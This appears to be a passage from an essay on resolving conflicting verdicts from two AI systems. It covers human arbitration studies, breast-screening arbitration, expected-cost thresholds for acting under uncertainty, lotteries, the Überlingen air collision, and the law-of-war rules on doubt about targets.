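The weights could also be derived from public opinion. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) proposed asking many people to compare pairs of outcomes, modeling each person's preferences, and using a voting rule to choose in new cases. Voting on three or more options can produce a cycle, in which a majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, prove that if the modeled preferences never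 produce such cycles, many well-known voting rules choose the same option. A designer then has less need to defend a particular rule, but still has to decide whose preferences to collect. For a strike, the people in the village have an obvious claim to be included but are the least likely to be asked.

Whoever has the authority should set the scales and weights before seeing the case, so that they can't adjust them to make their preferred option win. They should then test how much the weights matter. In the original example, following the vehicle wins as long as B's view has between 20% and 80% of the weight, so two commanders who disagree considerably about the principles could still give the same order. If both systems had scored following the vehicle 4 instead of 8, it could never win. The decision would then switch from letting the vehicle go to striking now once B's weight passed 50%,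 and the commanders would have to settle which principle to act on.

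## Do people decide well when the conflict is passed to them?

If the systems can't settle a conflict, an organization can pass it to a person. This makes the decision more accurate only if people can pick the right system more often than chance. Researchers have tested this by giving people advice from several AI systems. Breast-screening programs have long faced a similar problem, because two readers often judge the same mammogram differently.

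### Advice from several systems

In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people made 50 predictions each. Depending on the group, they predicted whether an American earned over $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Each person gave an answer, read advice and short explanations from one, three or five AI systems, and answered again. Every system was right in 35 of the 50 cases (70%). Before the advice, people were right 64% of the time.

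On the income task, people who consulted three systems did better than people who consulted one (73.7% against 70.6%). The same was true on the dating task (about 68% against 64%), but three systems did not clearly help on the reoffending task. People who consulted five systems did not do clearly better than people who consulted one on any task.

The effect of a five-system panel depended on how it split. People whose first answer differed from the majority's switched to the majority's answer this often:

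| Task | Panel unanimous | Panel split 4–1 | Panel split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Unanimous panels of AI systems were persuasive even when they were wrong. People who started with the right answer kept it only 21–42% of the time when all three systems contradicted them, compared with 60–75% when one of the three agreed with them.

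After a 3–2 split, people relied on the majority much less, but their accuracy didn't change significantly on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba think the conflicting advice confused them. They may be right, but a 3–2 vote also contains little information. If the systems' errors were independent, a 3–2 majority would be right 70% of the time, so even someone who always followed it would gain only six percentage points. A gain that small would be hard to detect in groups of about 30 people.

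These panels always had a majority, which systems A and B can't have when they disagree. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) came closer to the officer's position in *Does More Advice Help?* by adding one second opinion to the advice of one AI. In their first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. The AI judged 15 of them correctly. The second opinions came from other people, who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

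People followed the AI less when a second opinion contradicted it, whether or not the AI was right. In Lu and colleagues' statistical model, when the AI was right, a typical person followed it 87% of the time with no second opinion and 67–73% of the time with a contradicting one. When the AI was wrong, the rate fell from 79% to 49–59%. The drop was larger when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so accuracy didn't improve overall.

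People also listened to advisers who deserved little attention. An adviser who agreed with the AI on only six of the 20 reviews can't have been right about more than 11. Yet when these advisers contradicted the AI, people's reliance on it fell about as much as when the others did.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some of the 516 participants that the second opinion came from another AI model. This made no clear difference. In two of the four groups that received second opinions, people were significantly less accurate than those who received none. In a third experiment with 336 people, some could request a second opinion. Those who did were less likely to accept wrong advice and no more likely to reject right advice, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

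In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a different reaction to disagreement when 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some people also saw the AI's separate conclusion from each source. The combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not those conclusions agreed. People followed the advice more when they saw the conclusions agree, but seeing them disagree had no effect. They may have ignored the disagreement because they still had a combined recommendation to fall back on. Showing people a disagreement did not reliably make them more accurate in either study.

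### Judging the case before seeing the verdicts

A person may decide better by judging the case independently than by judging an AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of handling a conflict between a person and an AI, using over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. Either the person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision, or a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

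People who saw the AI's advice mostly stuck to their own answers. When the AI contradicted them and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time, while a tiebreaker reached that answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker agreed with them 47% of the time. The AI was right in about 21 of every 34 conflicts, so overall tiebreakers were right in about 62% of conflicts and advised people in about 52%.

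The tiebreakers settled conflicts no better than a rule of always following the AI, which would also have been right about 62% of the time. No such rule is available for A and B, because neither is more reliable, so an officer who could match that 62% would improve on a coin toss.

The tiebreaker has to be good at the task. People could spot fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, and tiebreaking on those reviews did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations. Berger and colleagues also reconstructed the tiebreaks from answers people had given separately, so no tiebreaker knew there was a conflict or felt responsible for settling it. An officer can preserve some of this independence by writing down a judgment of the footage before looking at the verdicts, or by asking a colleague who hasn't seen them.

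### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, proposed a "rule of disagreement" for hospitals. If a diagnostic AI contradicts the physician in charge, the physician has to ask a second physician. *Agree to disagree*, a published reply, explains their reasoning that a physician who faces a contrary opinion has more to justify than one who doesn't. With a human colleague, the physician can exchange reasons and find out why they disagree. An AI system is too opaque for this, so the physician needs another person to discuss the case with. The first physician still makes the final decision and remains responsible for it.

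Some conflicts require correcting an error rather than consulting a colleague. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022, *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*) distinguish real disagreements from physician mistakes and machine malfunctions. If a physician copies a patient's earlier cancer treatment incorrectly, or an AI misreads an image and diagnoses late-stage cancer in a patient with no complaints, somebody can find the error and fix it. The disagreement is real if the physician sees no cancer, the AI reports early-stage cancer, and the physician can understand how the AI might have reached that result.

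*Agree to disagree* questions whether a physician has less to justify when the AI agrees. This is a good objection, because a physician and an AI can make the same mistake, and under the rule, no colleague would be brought in to catch it. Another reply, *Are physicians requesting a second opinion really engaging in a reason-giving dialectic?*, challenges the idea that physicians who consult each other exchange reasons in the way the rule requires.

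*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) tests the rule on an invented case. A 75-year-old patient with a history of bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician, Dr. Parker, would rather monitor the patient without treatment. Treatment only works if it starts promptly, so waiting for a second physician could harm the patient. The second physician might also recommend a third option, which would leave three opinions to reconcile.

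Pozzi and colleagues think such a disagreement can be valuable and doesn't have to be settled in favor of either side. The AI has compared the patient with many similar ones, and Dr. Parker has heard about the patient's bad experiences with blood thinners, so each has information the other lacks. The conflict might lead Dr. Parker to choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had suggested at first. This approach is sensible for treatments that come in degrees. It helps less with deciding whether a vehicle is military, because that question has no middle answer, although the officer may still find a middle course of action.

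Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026) proposes MEDLEY, which would apply a similar idea to conflicts between machines. It runs many AI models on the same patient and keeps their disagreements. By default, the doctor sees the consensus and how uncertain it is, and can open the minority diagnoses when a case seems complex. In a demonstration with over 30 language models, one model trained on data from the Eastern Mediterranean flagged a genetic condition that all the others missed. But the patients were invented, and no doctor had to decide whether that model was right.

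Kempt and Nagel's argument applies only partly when the disagreement is between two machines. The officer can ask A and B for reasons, but those reasons may have little to do with how the systems reached their verdicts, so a human colleague is still useful. But the rule assumes that a physician has already examined the patient, whereas the officer may be the first person to look at the vehicle. If the officer only picks one of the two verdicts, no person has examined the vehicle. Providing what the rule provides in a hospital would take two people, one to assess the footage and another to question that assessment.

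### How breast screening settles conflicting readings

In Britain's breast-screening program, two trained readers each decide from a mammogram whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a further review called arbitration settles it. Some centers also review cases that both readers want to recall. Disagreements between readers matter because some of them involve cancer. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that in a program with two independent readers, 23% of the cancers that screening found had been missed by one of the readers.

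Warren, Venton and colleagues studied what happens when an AI replaces the second reader in breast screening (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 2026). They used past mammograms from 45,602 women and had pairs of readers arbitrate as they would in normal work. They also knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer at that screening or in the following 39 months, so they could count cancers the original readers had missed.

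| | Two human readers | One human reader and an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to arbitration | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Cancers flagged by at least one reader | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer cleared after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The AI flagged many cancers that doctors found only later, but arbitration removed most of this advantage. Arbitrators discarded about one in seven of the cancers flagged by at least one reader when both readers were human, and about one in four when one reader was the AI.

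The arbiters overruled the AI's recall of 2,400 women. About one in 26 of those recalls was correct, because 93 of the women had cancer or received a diagnosis later. But in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbiters had little reason to believe it.

Other programs add an AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,356 women in Germany screened this way. If a radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, it went to a conference of two readers and a program director. The AI added 861 cases to the conference, which led to 149 more recalls and raised the number of cancers found by 10, to 115. The study can't show how many correct findings the conference dismissed, because women were counted as cancer-free if the conference recommended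 no further tests.

Studies of later diagnoses suggest that conferences dismiss some real cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined cancers that Swiss doctors had diagnosed between screenings. A conference had already discussed 26.1% of them at the previous screening and dismissed about half of those without further tests.

The value of a second look also depends on whether the AI or the radiologists raised the alarm. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, an AI warned German radiologists about 2,233 mammograms that they had read as normal. They accepted 1,077 of the warnings and found 204 cancers, or one for every 11 warnings. Radiologists also sent 8,032 mammograms to a conference although the AI had classified them as normal, and 20 of those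 women had cancer, or one in 400. Hospitals could use such figures to decide which conflicts deserve the most time.

The large Swedish MASAI trial used AI differently. Lehnen and colleagues explain that the AI sent low-risk and medium-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and supported the radiologists as they read. Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while two radiologists without it detected 73.8%. This is good evidence for AI-assisted reading, but the trial didn't test a way of settling conflicts between independent verdicts.

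All of these studies examine how arbiters treat an AI that disagrees with a human reader, so they don't test how well arbiters would choose between two AIs.

### What influences the arbiter

Conflicts can quickly use up an arbiter's time. If A and B assess 400 vehicles in a shift and disagree about 10.8% of them, the officer has to review 43, which takes over seven hours at ten minutes each. At one of Warren and colleagues' two centers, using the AI more than doubled the number of arbitrations. Military commanders may have far less time for each case than radiologists do.

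An arbiter who sees only what the systems saw can add another reading of the same evidence. New evidence, such as a patrol's report, can add much more, but it can also mislead. The arbiters overruled the AI's correct decisions to recall 93 women. Of these women, 75% had earlier mammograms on file, compared with 51% of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the AI. The AI didn't use earlier images. Warren and colleagues suggest that some arbiters may have dismissed the AI's finding because they saw no change since the last mammogram.

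Arbiters can be tempted to dismiss cases, since that is the most convenient verdict. In Warren and colleagues' study, 93% of the cases that went to arbitration involved women without cancer, so an arbiter who dismissed every case would usually have been right but would have missed every cancer among them. One remedy is to tell arbiters which error matters more. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers reviewed women whom only the AI had flagged for recall, with instructions to recall them even for subtle changes that might indicate cancer.

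The officer may find one verdict convenient because it fits the plan for the day. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. A physician who overrules a single reliable AI has to explain why. A conflict between A and B makes the problem worse, because the officer can justify either verdict by citing a system that is right 90% of the time.

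Arbiters may also favor their colleagues. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, an AI's findings differed from the radiologist's report on 546 of 650 scans, and the specialist who reviewed the differences agreed with the report on all but two. The AI may have performed badly, but the specialist's opinion alone can't rule out a preference for the human report.

In many screening programs, the arbiter isn't independent either. In the program described in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the arbiter could see both earlier decisions and might have made one of them. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that British readers agreed more often when the first reader was the more experienced of the two. An officer who helped choose system A, or who knows that a respected commander trusts it, could be biased in the same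 way.

Seeing an AI's output can change a whole group's judgment. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and discussed them before deciding. With AI support, they correctly cleared more healthy women (86% instead of 67%) but detected fewer cancers (75% instead of 81%). They missed 39 cancers they had found without the AI and found 16 they had missed without it.

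### Who answers for the choice

Whoever settles the conflict may later have to answer for the decision. Kempt and colleagues point out that a physician has to take responsibility for a diagnosis, while the machine that challenged it can't. They suggest that as AI does more of the diagnostic work, a physician's responsibility may stay the same, but the blame they deserve for an error may change.

The same distinction applies to the officer. They are responsible in the sense that they must explain the choice, but how much blame they deserve for a wrong one depends on what they could reasonably have done. An officer who overlooked a clearly visible red cross deserves much more blame than one who had thirty seconds, blurred footage and no record of how the systems perform on such vehicles. In the second case, more of the blame belongs to the people who bought the systems, set the workload and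 wrote the procedure, and to any supplier that concealed a known defect.

Under those conditions, referral only shifts the blame to the officer. The officer may do no better than a coin toss, but investigators will find that a person made the decision and may look no further. Referral adds information only if the officer knows or can find out something the systems missed, or can at least read the footage well enough to be right in clearly more than half of such conflicts. The officer also needs real authority to choose either verdict, which is missing if superiors always demand an explanation for rejecting A but never for rejecting B.

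An organization can't tell whether its arbiters improve decisions unless it also follows up the cases they dismiss. In Warren and colleagues' study, arbiters overruled the recall of 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only after that screening. Without the 39 months of follow-up, those 80 cases would have looked like false alarms.

When the systems disagree about values, referring the decision to a person can give it authority rather than add information. No doctor has a track record of being right about whether to save the most lives or the most years of life, but a hospital can authorize someone to choose. That person should usually be whoever sets the hospital's policy, not the doctor on the night shift. If the same conflict keeps reaching individual doctors, the hospital is leaving them to make its policy one patient at a time, and which patient gets a bed may depend on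 which doctor is on duty.

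## What should be done while the disagreement is unresolved?

Sometimes the officer has to act before anyone can settle which system is right. The officer then has to decide whether the vehicle is likely enough to be military to justify an attack, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### How sure one has to be to act

Let p be the probability that acting is right, which here means that the vehicle is military. An attack is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and holding fire is a mistake with probability p. Multiplying each probability by the cost of the mistake gives the expected cost of each option. Attacking has the lower expected cost only if

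(1 − p) × cost of wrongful action < p × cost of wrongful inaction

which rearranges to

p > cost of wrongful action ÷ (cost of wrongful action + cost of wrongful inaction)

If destroying a civilian vehicle is nine times worse than letting a military one go, the officer should fire only if the probability that the vehicle is military is above 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. When the prior probability is 50% and the two systems' verdicts cancel, the probability stays at 50%, so the officer should hold fire.

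The same disagreement doesn't always rule out an attack. Suppose a patrol saw the vehicle launch a rocket, and this put the probability at 97% before either system answered. If the verdicts cancel, the probability is still 97%, which is above the threshold. An officer who held fire after every disagreement would be ignoring evidence like the patrol's sighting.

The figure of nine is a value judgment that can't be derived from accuracy records, but it often doesn't have to be exact. At 50%, anyone who thinks a wrongful attack is the worse mistake should hold fire. At 97%, attacking is the better choice under the formula unless a wrongful attack is more than 32 times worse. People who think some acts are wrong whatever is at stake will reject the formula for those acts, and the law of war has its own presumptions about doubtful targets.

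### Requiring both systems or accepting either

An organization can also choose a fixed rule in advance. It can require both systems to say "military" before an attack, or accept a "military" from either. If each system is right about 90% of military vehicles and 90% of civilian ones, the rules produce these errors:

| Rule for attacking | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, correlation 0.4 | Misses, correlation 0.4 |
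|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both must say yes | 1% | 19% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Either suffices | 19% | 1% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The both-must-agree rule produces a false alarm only if both systems are wrong about the same civilian vehicle, but it produces a miss if even one system is wrong. The rule protects less against false alarms when the systems' errors are correlated, because they are then wrong together more often.

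Suppose 500 of 1,000 vehicles are military, each system misclassifies 10% of the military vehicles and 10% of the civilian ones, and a miss counts as 1 unit of harm and a false alarm as 9. Using one system alone then causes 500 units of harm. Requiring both systems to identify a vehicle as military reduces this to 140 if their errors are independent and to 284 if the correlation is 0.4. Accepting an identification from either system raises it to 860 if their errors are independent and to 716 if the correlation is 0.4.

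The both-must-agree rule can still permit attacks that the threshold forbids. On the road where one vehicle in ten is military, two independent "military" verdicts raise the probability that a vehicle is military to exactly 90%. If the systems' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the same verdicts raise it to only 67%, so the officer should hold fire even though the systems agree.

Safety engineers face the same choice when they design automatic shutdowns, and they often use a compromise called two-out-of-three voting. The machine shuts down if at least two of three sensors detect danger, so one faulty sensor can't cause or prevent a shutdown by itself. If the sensors are independent and each is 90% accurate, the rates of needless and missed shutdowns both fall from 10% to 2.8%, as they do with a majority of three AI systems. When one sensor is out for repair, the engineers have to decide whether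 to require both remaining sensors for a shutdown or just one, which is the choice an officer with only A and B always faces.

A hospital can combine the two rules. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models this for mammograms, using two cut-offs. A test score above the higher cut-off rules disease in, and a score below the lower one rules it out. Correlation between the tests affects ruling in and ruling out in opposite ways, as in the table.

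Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested a strict version of the both-must-agree rule on data from prisons in Catalonia. They built 78 models of similar accuracy and flagged a person as likely to return to prison only if every model did. Among 1,881 people released in 2019, the rule wrongly flagged 27.8% of those who stayed out of prison for five years and missed 31.1% of those who returned. The single models they started from wrongly flagged 43.0% and missed 17.0% on average.

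That means about 200 fewer false alarms and 77 more misses, so the rule does less harm overall if a miss is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Singh and Castillo defend it with the legal principle of deciding in the defendant's favor when in doubt. The rule also had a higher average accuracy across the two groups than combining the models or picking one at random.

Part of this success probably came from the training data. It lacked people released between 2015 and 2018 who had stayed out of prison, because five years had not yet passed since their release. So about 55% of the training cases were people who returned to prison, compared with 29% of the test cases, and a rule that favored "low risk" helped correct the imbalance. The models' errors also overlapped heavily. If 78 models had erred independently, they would almost never have flagged anyone unanimously.

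### When doing nothing is the dangerous choice

Suspending judgment about an action usually amounts to not acting, and that can be the worse mistake. Suppose two systems disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, and leaving sepsis untreated is nine times worse than giving antibiotics needlessly. Treatment is then justified if the probability of sepsis is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If 20% of similar patients have sepsis and the two verdicts cancel out, the probability remains 20%, so the doctor should treat the patient. In this case, it makes more sense to treat when either system reports sepsis than to require both to report it.

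The threshold can be lower still for a ship's crew whose systems disagree about whether an approaching object is a missile. If the object can't be a passenger plane, firing at it by mistake wastes an interceptor, while failing to fire at a missile may kill the crew. If failing to fire is 99 times worse, the crew should fire at anything with more than a 1% chance of being a missile. If the object could be a passenger plane, the threshold may rise above 50%. The right response therefore differs between the two cases, even if the same systems give the same verdicts in both.

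The safe default also depends on what people use the verdict for. Singh and Castillo base their argument on the punitive use of risk scores, where overestimating the risk harms the prisoner. But prison staff in Catalonia also use the scores to design rehabilitation programs. If places go to high-risk prisoners first, the lowest available score could help someone get parole but keep them out of a program. An organization that uses one verdict for two decisions may therefore need a different default for each.

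### Waiting for more information

More information is worth having only if it could change the decision. Suppose the officer's probability is 50%, the threshold is 90%, and a patrol can inspect the vehicle. If the patrol is right 95% of the time, a report of "military" raises the probability to 95% and justifies an attack. Waiting for the report halves the expected loss, from 0.5 to 0.25 units. If the patrol is right only 80% of the time, a report of "military" raises the probability only to 80%, so the officer would hold fire whatever the patrol reported. The report could then affect the decision only in combination with other evidence.

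Waiting risks little when the officer would otherwise hold fire, because if the vehicle escapes before the patrol arrives, the result is the same as if the officer had decided not to attack. Waiting can do more harm when the best alternative is to act at once. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is 50% likely to have sepsis and can get a conclusive test result in an hour. Waiting avoids needless antibiotics if the patient doesn't have sepsis, but delays treatment if they do. Since the two are equally likely, waiting is worthwhile only if the hour's delay would do less harm than the needless antibiotics.

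It can be hard to know when to stop waiting. *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* (AlHamidi, Khanbayov et al., 2026) models a planner who can help a limited number of people and must choose one date to do it. Each period, noisy warning signs help the planner learn who is at risk, but those at highest risk tend to drop out first, and the planner can no longer help them.

AlHamidi and colleagues studied 30 versions of this problem. In 29 of them, they found two populations that had no best date in common but that the planner could not tell apart after two periods of observation, however many people the planner observed. After four periods, they found such pairs in only three versions. But in most cases where the observations identified the best date, it had already passed. Among the dates still available, acting at once was the best choice much more often than waiting longer.

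The losses from choosing the wrong date were often small. After two periods, the median unavoidable loss in the ambiguous cases was at least 1.4% of the achievable benefit. The model is also about when to help a whole population, not whether to believe one of two verdicts. Still, it is a good reason to set a deadline before gathering information, and to decide in advance what to do if the conflict is still unresolved by then.

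### When two channels give opposite orders

On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. According to the official German investigation (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004), an air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

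The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both planes descended until they collided.

Either the controller or TCAS alone could have prevented the accident. The BFU found that the controller's order would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The FAA concludes that the planes would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS. The collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

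Each crew did what its airline had trained it to do. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions, while the Boeing's operator taught its pilots to follow TCAS even when the controller's instructions conflicted with it. The BFU listed incomplete and partly contradictory international rules among the causes. It also blamed the late discovery of the conflict and the practice of leaving one controller alone at night. Maintenance work had disabled the controller's visual collision warning and main telephone line.

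In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization strengthened its rules in March 2003, and the changes took effect that November. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in January 2001, when one Japan Air Lines plane followed a controller's mistaken order to descend and another followed TCAS. The sudden maneuver to avoid the collision seriously injured nine people.

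The case for giving TCAS priority holds even if it isn't right more often than controllers. TCAS coordinates its instructions, so that one plane climbs while the other descends, and it issues them only when other protections have failed. The controller at Überlingen didn't know what instructions TCAS had given either crew, and there was no time to discuss the conflict.

Even if A and B have no such difference, a priority rule can still be useful when several people have to coordinate. For example, when two self-driving cars meet on a narrow road, system A might tell both to keep left and system B might tell both to keep right. Either instruction is safe if both cars follow it, so the manufacturers should agree on one system even if neither is better. A single officer deciding about a single vehicle gains nothing from such coordination.

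A priority rule also needs a plan for when people break it. TCAS could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but the conditions for a reversal weren't met at Überlingen. A later version, published in 2008, allowed more reversals, which helps when one crew does the opposite of its TCAS instruction.

### Choosing by lot or always following one system

If two systems, A and B, are right equally often when they disagree, always following A is as accurate on average as tossing a coin to choose between them, but the errors are distributed differently. Suppose five employers use both systems to screen applicants, and A wrongly rejects Maria while B accepts her. All five employers reject her if they always follow A, but if each tosses its own coin, the chance that all five reject her is only 1 in 32. Another applicant, whom B wrongly rejects and A accepts, is no longer certain of five acceptances.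 Tossing coins leaves the expected number of wrongful rejections unchanged, but makes it much rarer for all five employers to wrongly reject the same person.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, call this harm systemic exclusion. They note that over 60% of the 100 largest US companies use the same hiring-software supplier. A lottery helps only if each employer runs its own, since a shared draw would again exclude the same people everywhere.

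Jain and colleagues also defend lotteries with the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. On this theory, people can have a claim to something scarce, such as a kidney, and a slightly stronger claim shouldn't completely override a weaker one. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with the kidney and another has 49%, always choosing the first is unfair to the second. A weighted lottery gives both patients a chance, with better odds for the one with the stronger claim.

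The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a lottery can be very unfair when one person's claim is much stronger than another's. If two patients' chances of survival are 99% and 1%, few people would think it fair for the second patient to win the kidney. Jain and colleagues therefore propose partial lotteries, which give some of the resources to the people with the strongest claims and draw lots only among those near the cut-off.

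They tested a version of this on Swiss unemployment data, using 11 models to predict who would remain out of work for at least a year. People whom every model ranked in the top quarter got help automatically. The rest of the help went by lottery, with better odds for people whom more models ranked there. With one type of model, the lottery distributed 32% of the help, yet the share going to people who did stay unemployed fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. With another type, it distributed 74%, and the share fell from 62.9% to 61.5%.

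A partial lottery needs a definition of a near-tie, and that definition can be arbitrary too. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) gives an example in which two research proposals each have a 50% chance of the last award. A small rise in a third proposal's score brings it into the draw, and all three then have a one-in-three chance. The paper proposes a lottery in which each proposal's chance changes gradually with the scores.

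Lotteries are a poor way to decide whether to attack. Suppose the vehicle is 50% likely to be military, and count a wrongful failure to attack as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful attack as 9. Holding fire then has an expected harm of 0.5 units and attacking 4.5. Tossing a coin between them has an expected harm of 2.5, five times that of holding fire. Jain and colleagues also reject lotteries in criminal justice, because courts should judge each defendant separately instead of comparing defendants' claims to something scarce. The same reasoning applies to the people in the vehicle, whose safety doesn't have to be rationed between them and anyone else.

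The choice between always following A and holding a lottery is closer for scarce goods. Always following A is predictable, so people can challenge a known defect, and Singh and Castillo note that the people affected often dislike random decisions. But lotteries spread the errors more widely and help an organization learn, whereas a hospital that always follows A never sees what would have happened to the patients B preferred. When A and B are nearly tied and many institutions use them, a published lottery seems fairer than a permanent preference for A. But a lottery would be disastrous when people have to coordinate, as the pilots did.

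### Reporting that the question is undecided

An organization should not present the result of any tie-breaking rule as a moral conclusion. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes a program that compares actions against a ranked list of ethical properties, such as protecting life, telling the truth and respecting privacy. Starting from the top rank, the program counts the properties each action violates and selects the action with fewer violations at the first rank where the counts differ. If an attacker asks where somebody is hiding, the program selects lying over telling the truth, because protecting life ranks above truthfulness.

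If two actions have the same violations at every rank, the program reports that it can't decide. Drechsler and Plump argue that an arbitrary tie-break would give "a false impression of ethical certainty". A person can then decide, the developers can add further properties, or the system can choose on grounds other than ethics, such as cost.

This kind of report would catch only some of the relevant cases. The program records whether an action endangers life, but not how many lives, so it could report a tie between endangering one person and endangering a hundred. It can also give a definite answer to a contested question. Suppose A and B both run the program, but A ranks privacy above preventing harm and B ranks it below. Neither would report any doubt, so someone would have to compare their answers to discover that the question is open.

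The earlier work on medical models, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, similarly recommends withholding unstable predictions and sending those cases to a person. It reports that this eliminates measurable conflict between models. That is partly because the disputed cases no longer have a machine prediction to count. The study didn't examine whether patients did better as a result.

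A report of "undecided" also can't replace a default, because something will happen while people read it. The officer's screen should show both the disagreement and the default, for example "systems disagree, hold fire unless new evidence arrives". If it showed only "do not attack", the officer might think both systems had judged the vehicle civilian and so see no reason to send a patrol.

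## What do the law and ethics of war require when AI systems disagree about a target?

Comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes doesn't settle whether an attack is lawful. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It predates modern AI, but it has rules for attackers who are in doubt about a target, and an officer whose AI systems disagree may well be in doubt.

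### The treaty rules

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it brings a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature, but a farmer's pick-up meets it only through its use, for example while it carries ammunition.

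Article 50 of the treaty also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if they are in doubt. Article 52 has a narrower presumption for objects, which covers only those normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If attackers doubt whether such an object is contributing to military action, they must presume that it isn't. This clearly covers a pick-up that may be carrying ammunition. It fits less well if the officer can't tell whether the vehicle is a pick-up or a rocket launcher, because a rocket launcher isn't normally used for civilian purposes.

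In both situations, Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. Article 51's rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

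More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but the United States, India, Israel and Turkey have not. The legal scholar Charles Trumbull notes in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that distinction and proportionality are binding as customary law even without the treaty. Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says the same of the duty to verify targets.

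The US Defense Department used to deny that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 it revised its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military objectives. Sari describes the American standard as an honest, good-faith belief, which rules out attacks based on "mere speculation". For example, knowing only that someone is a man of military age is not enough to justify attacking him.

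### Does a conflict between two systems count as doubt?

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether it makes the target a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. Systems A and B can disagree about any of these. One may have a better view, or a faulty video feed. They may agree that a pick-up is carrying ammunition but differ on whether that makes it a military vehicle. Or they may have judged the same vehicle at different times. If a bus carried soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, both systems could have been correct when they gave opposite verdicts. The duty to verify continues until the attack, so an officer who discovers that the verdicts were given at different times should go by the later one.

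If the officer can't find out why the systems disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't determine how much doubt there is, because the verdicts of two similarly reliable systems cancel out and leave the probability where the other evidence had put it.

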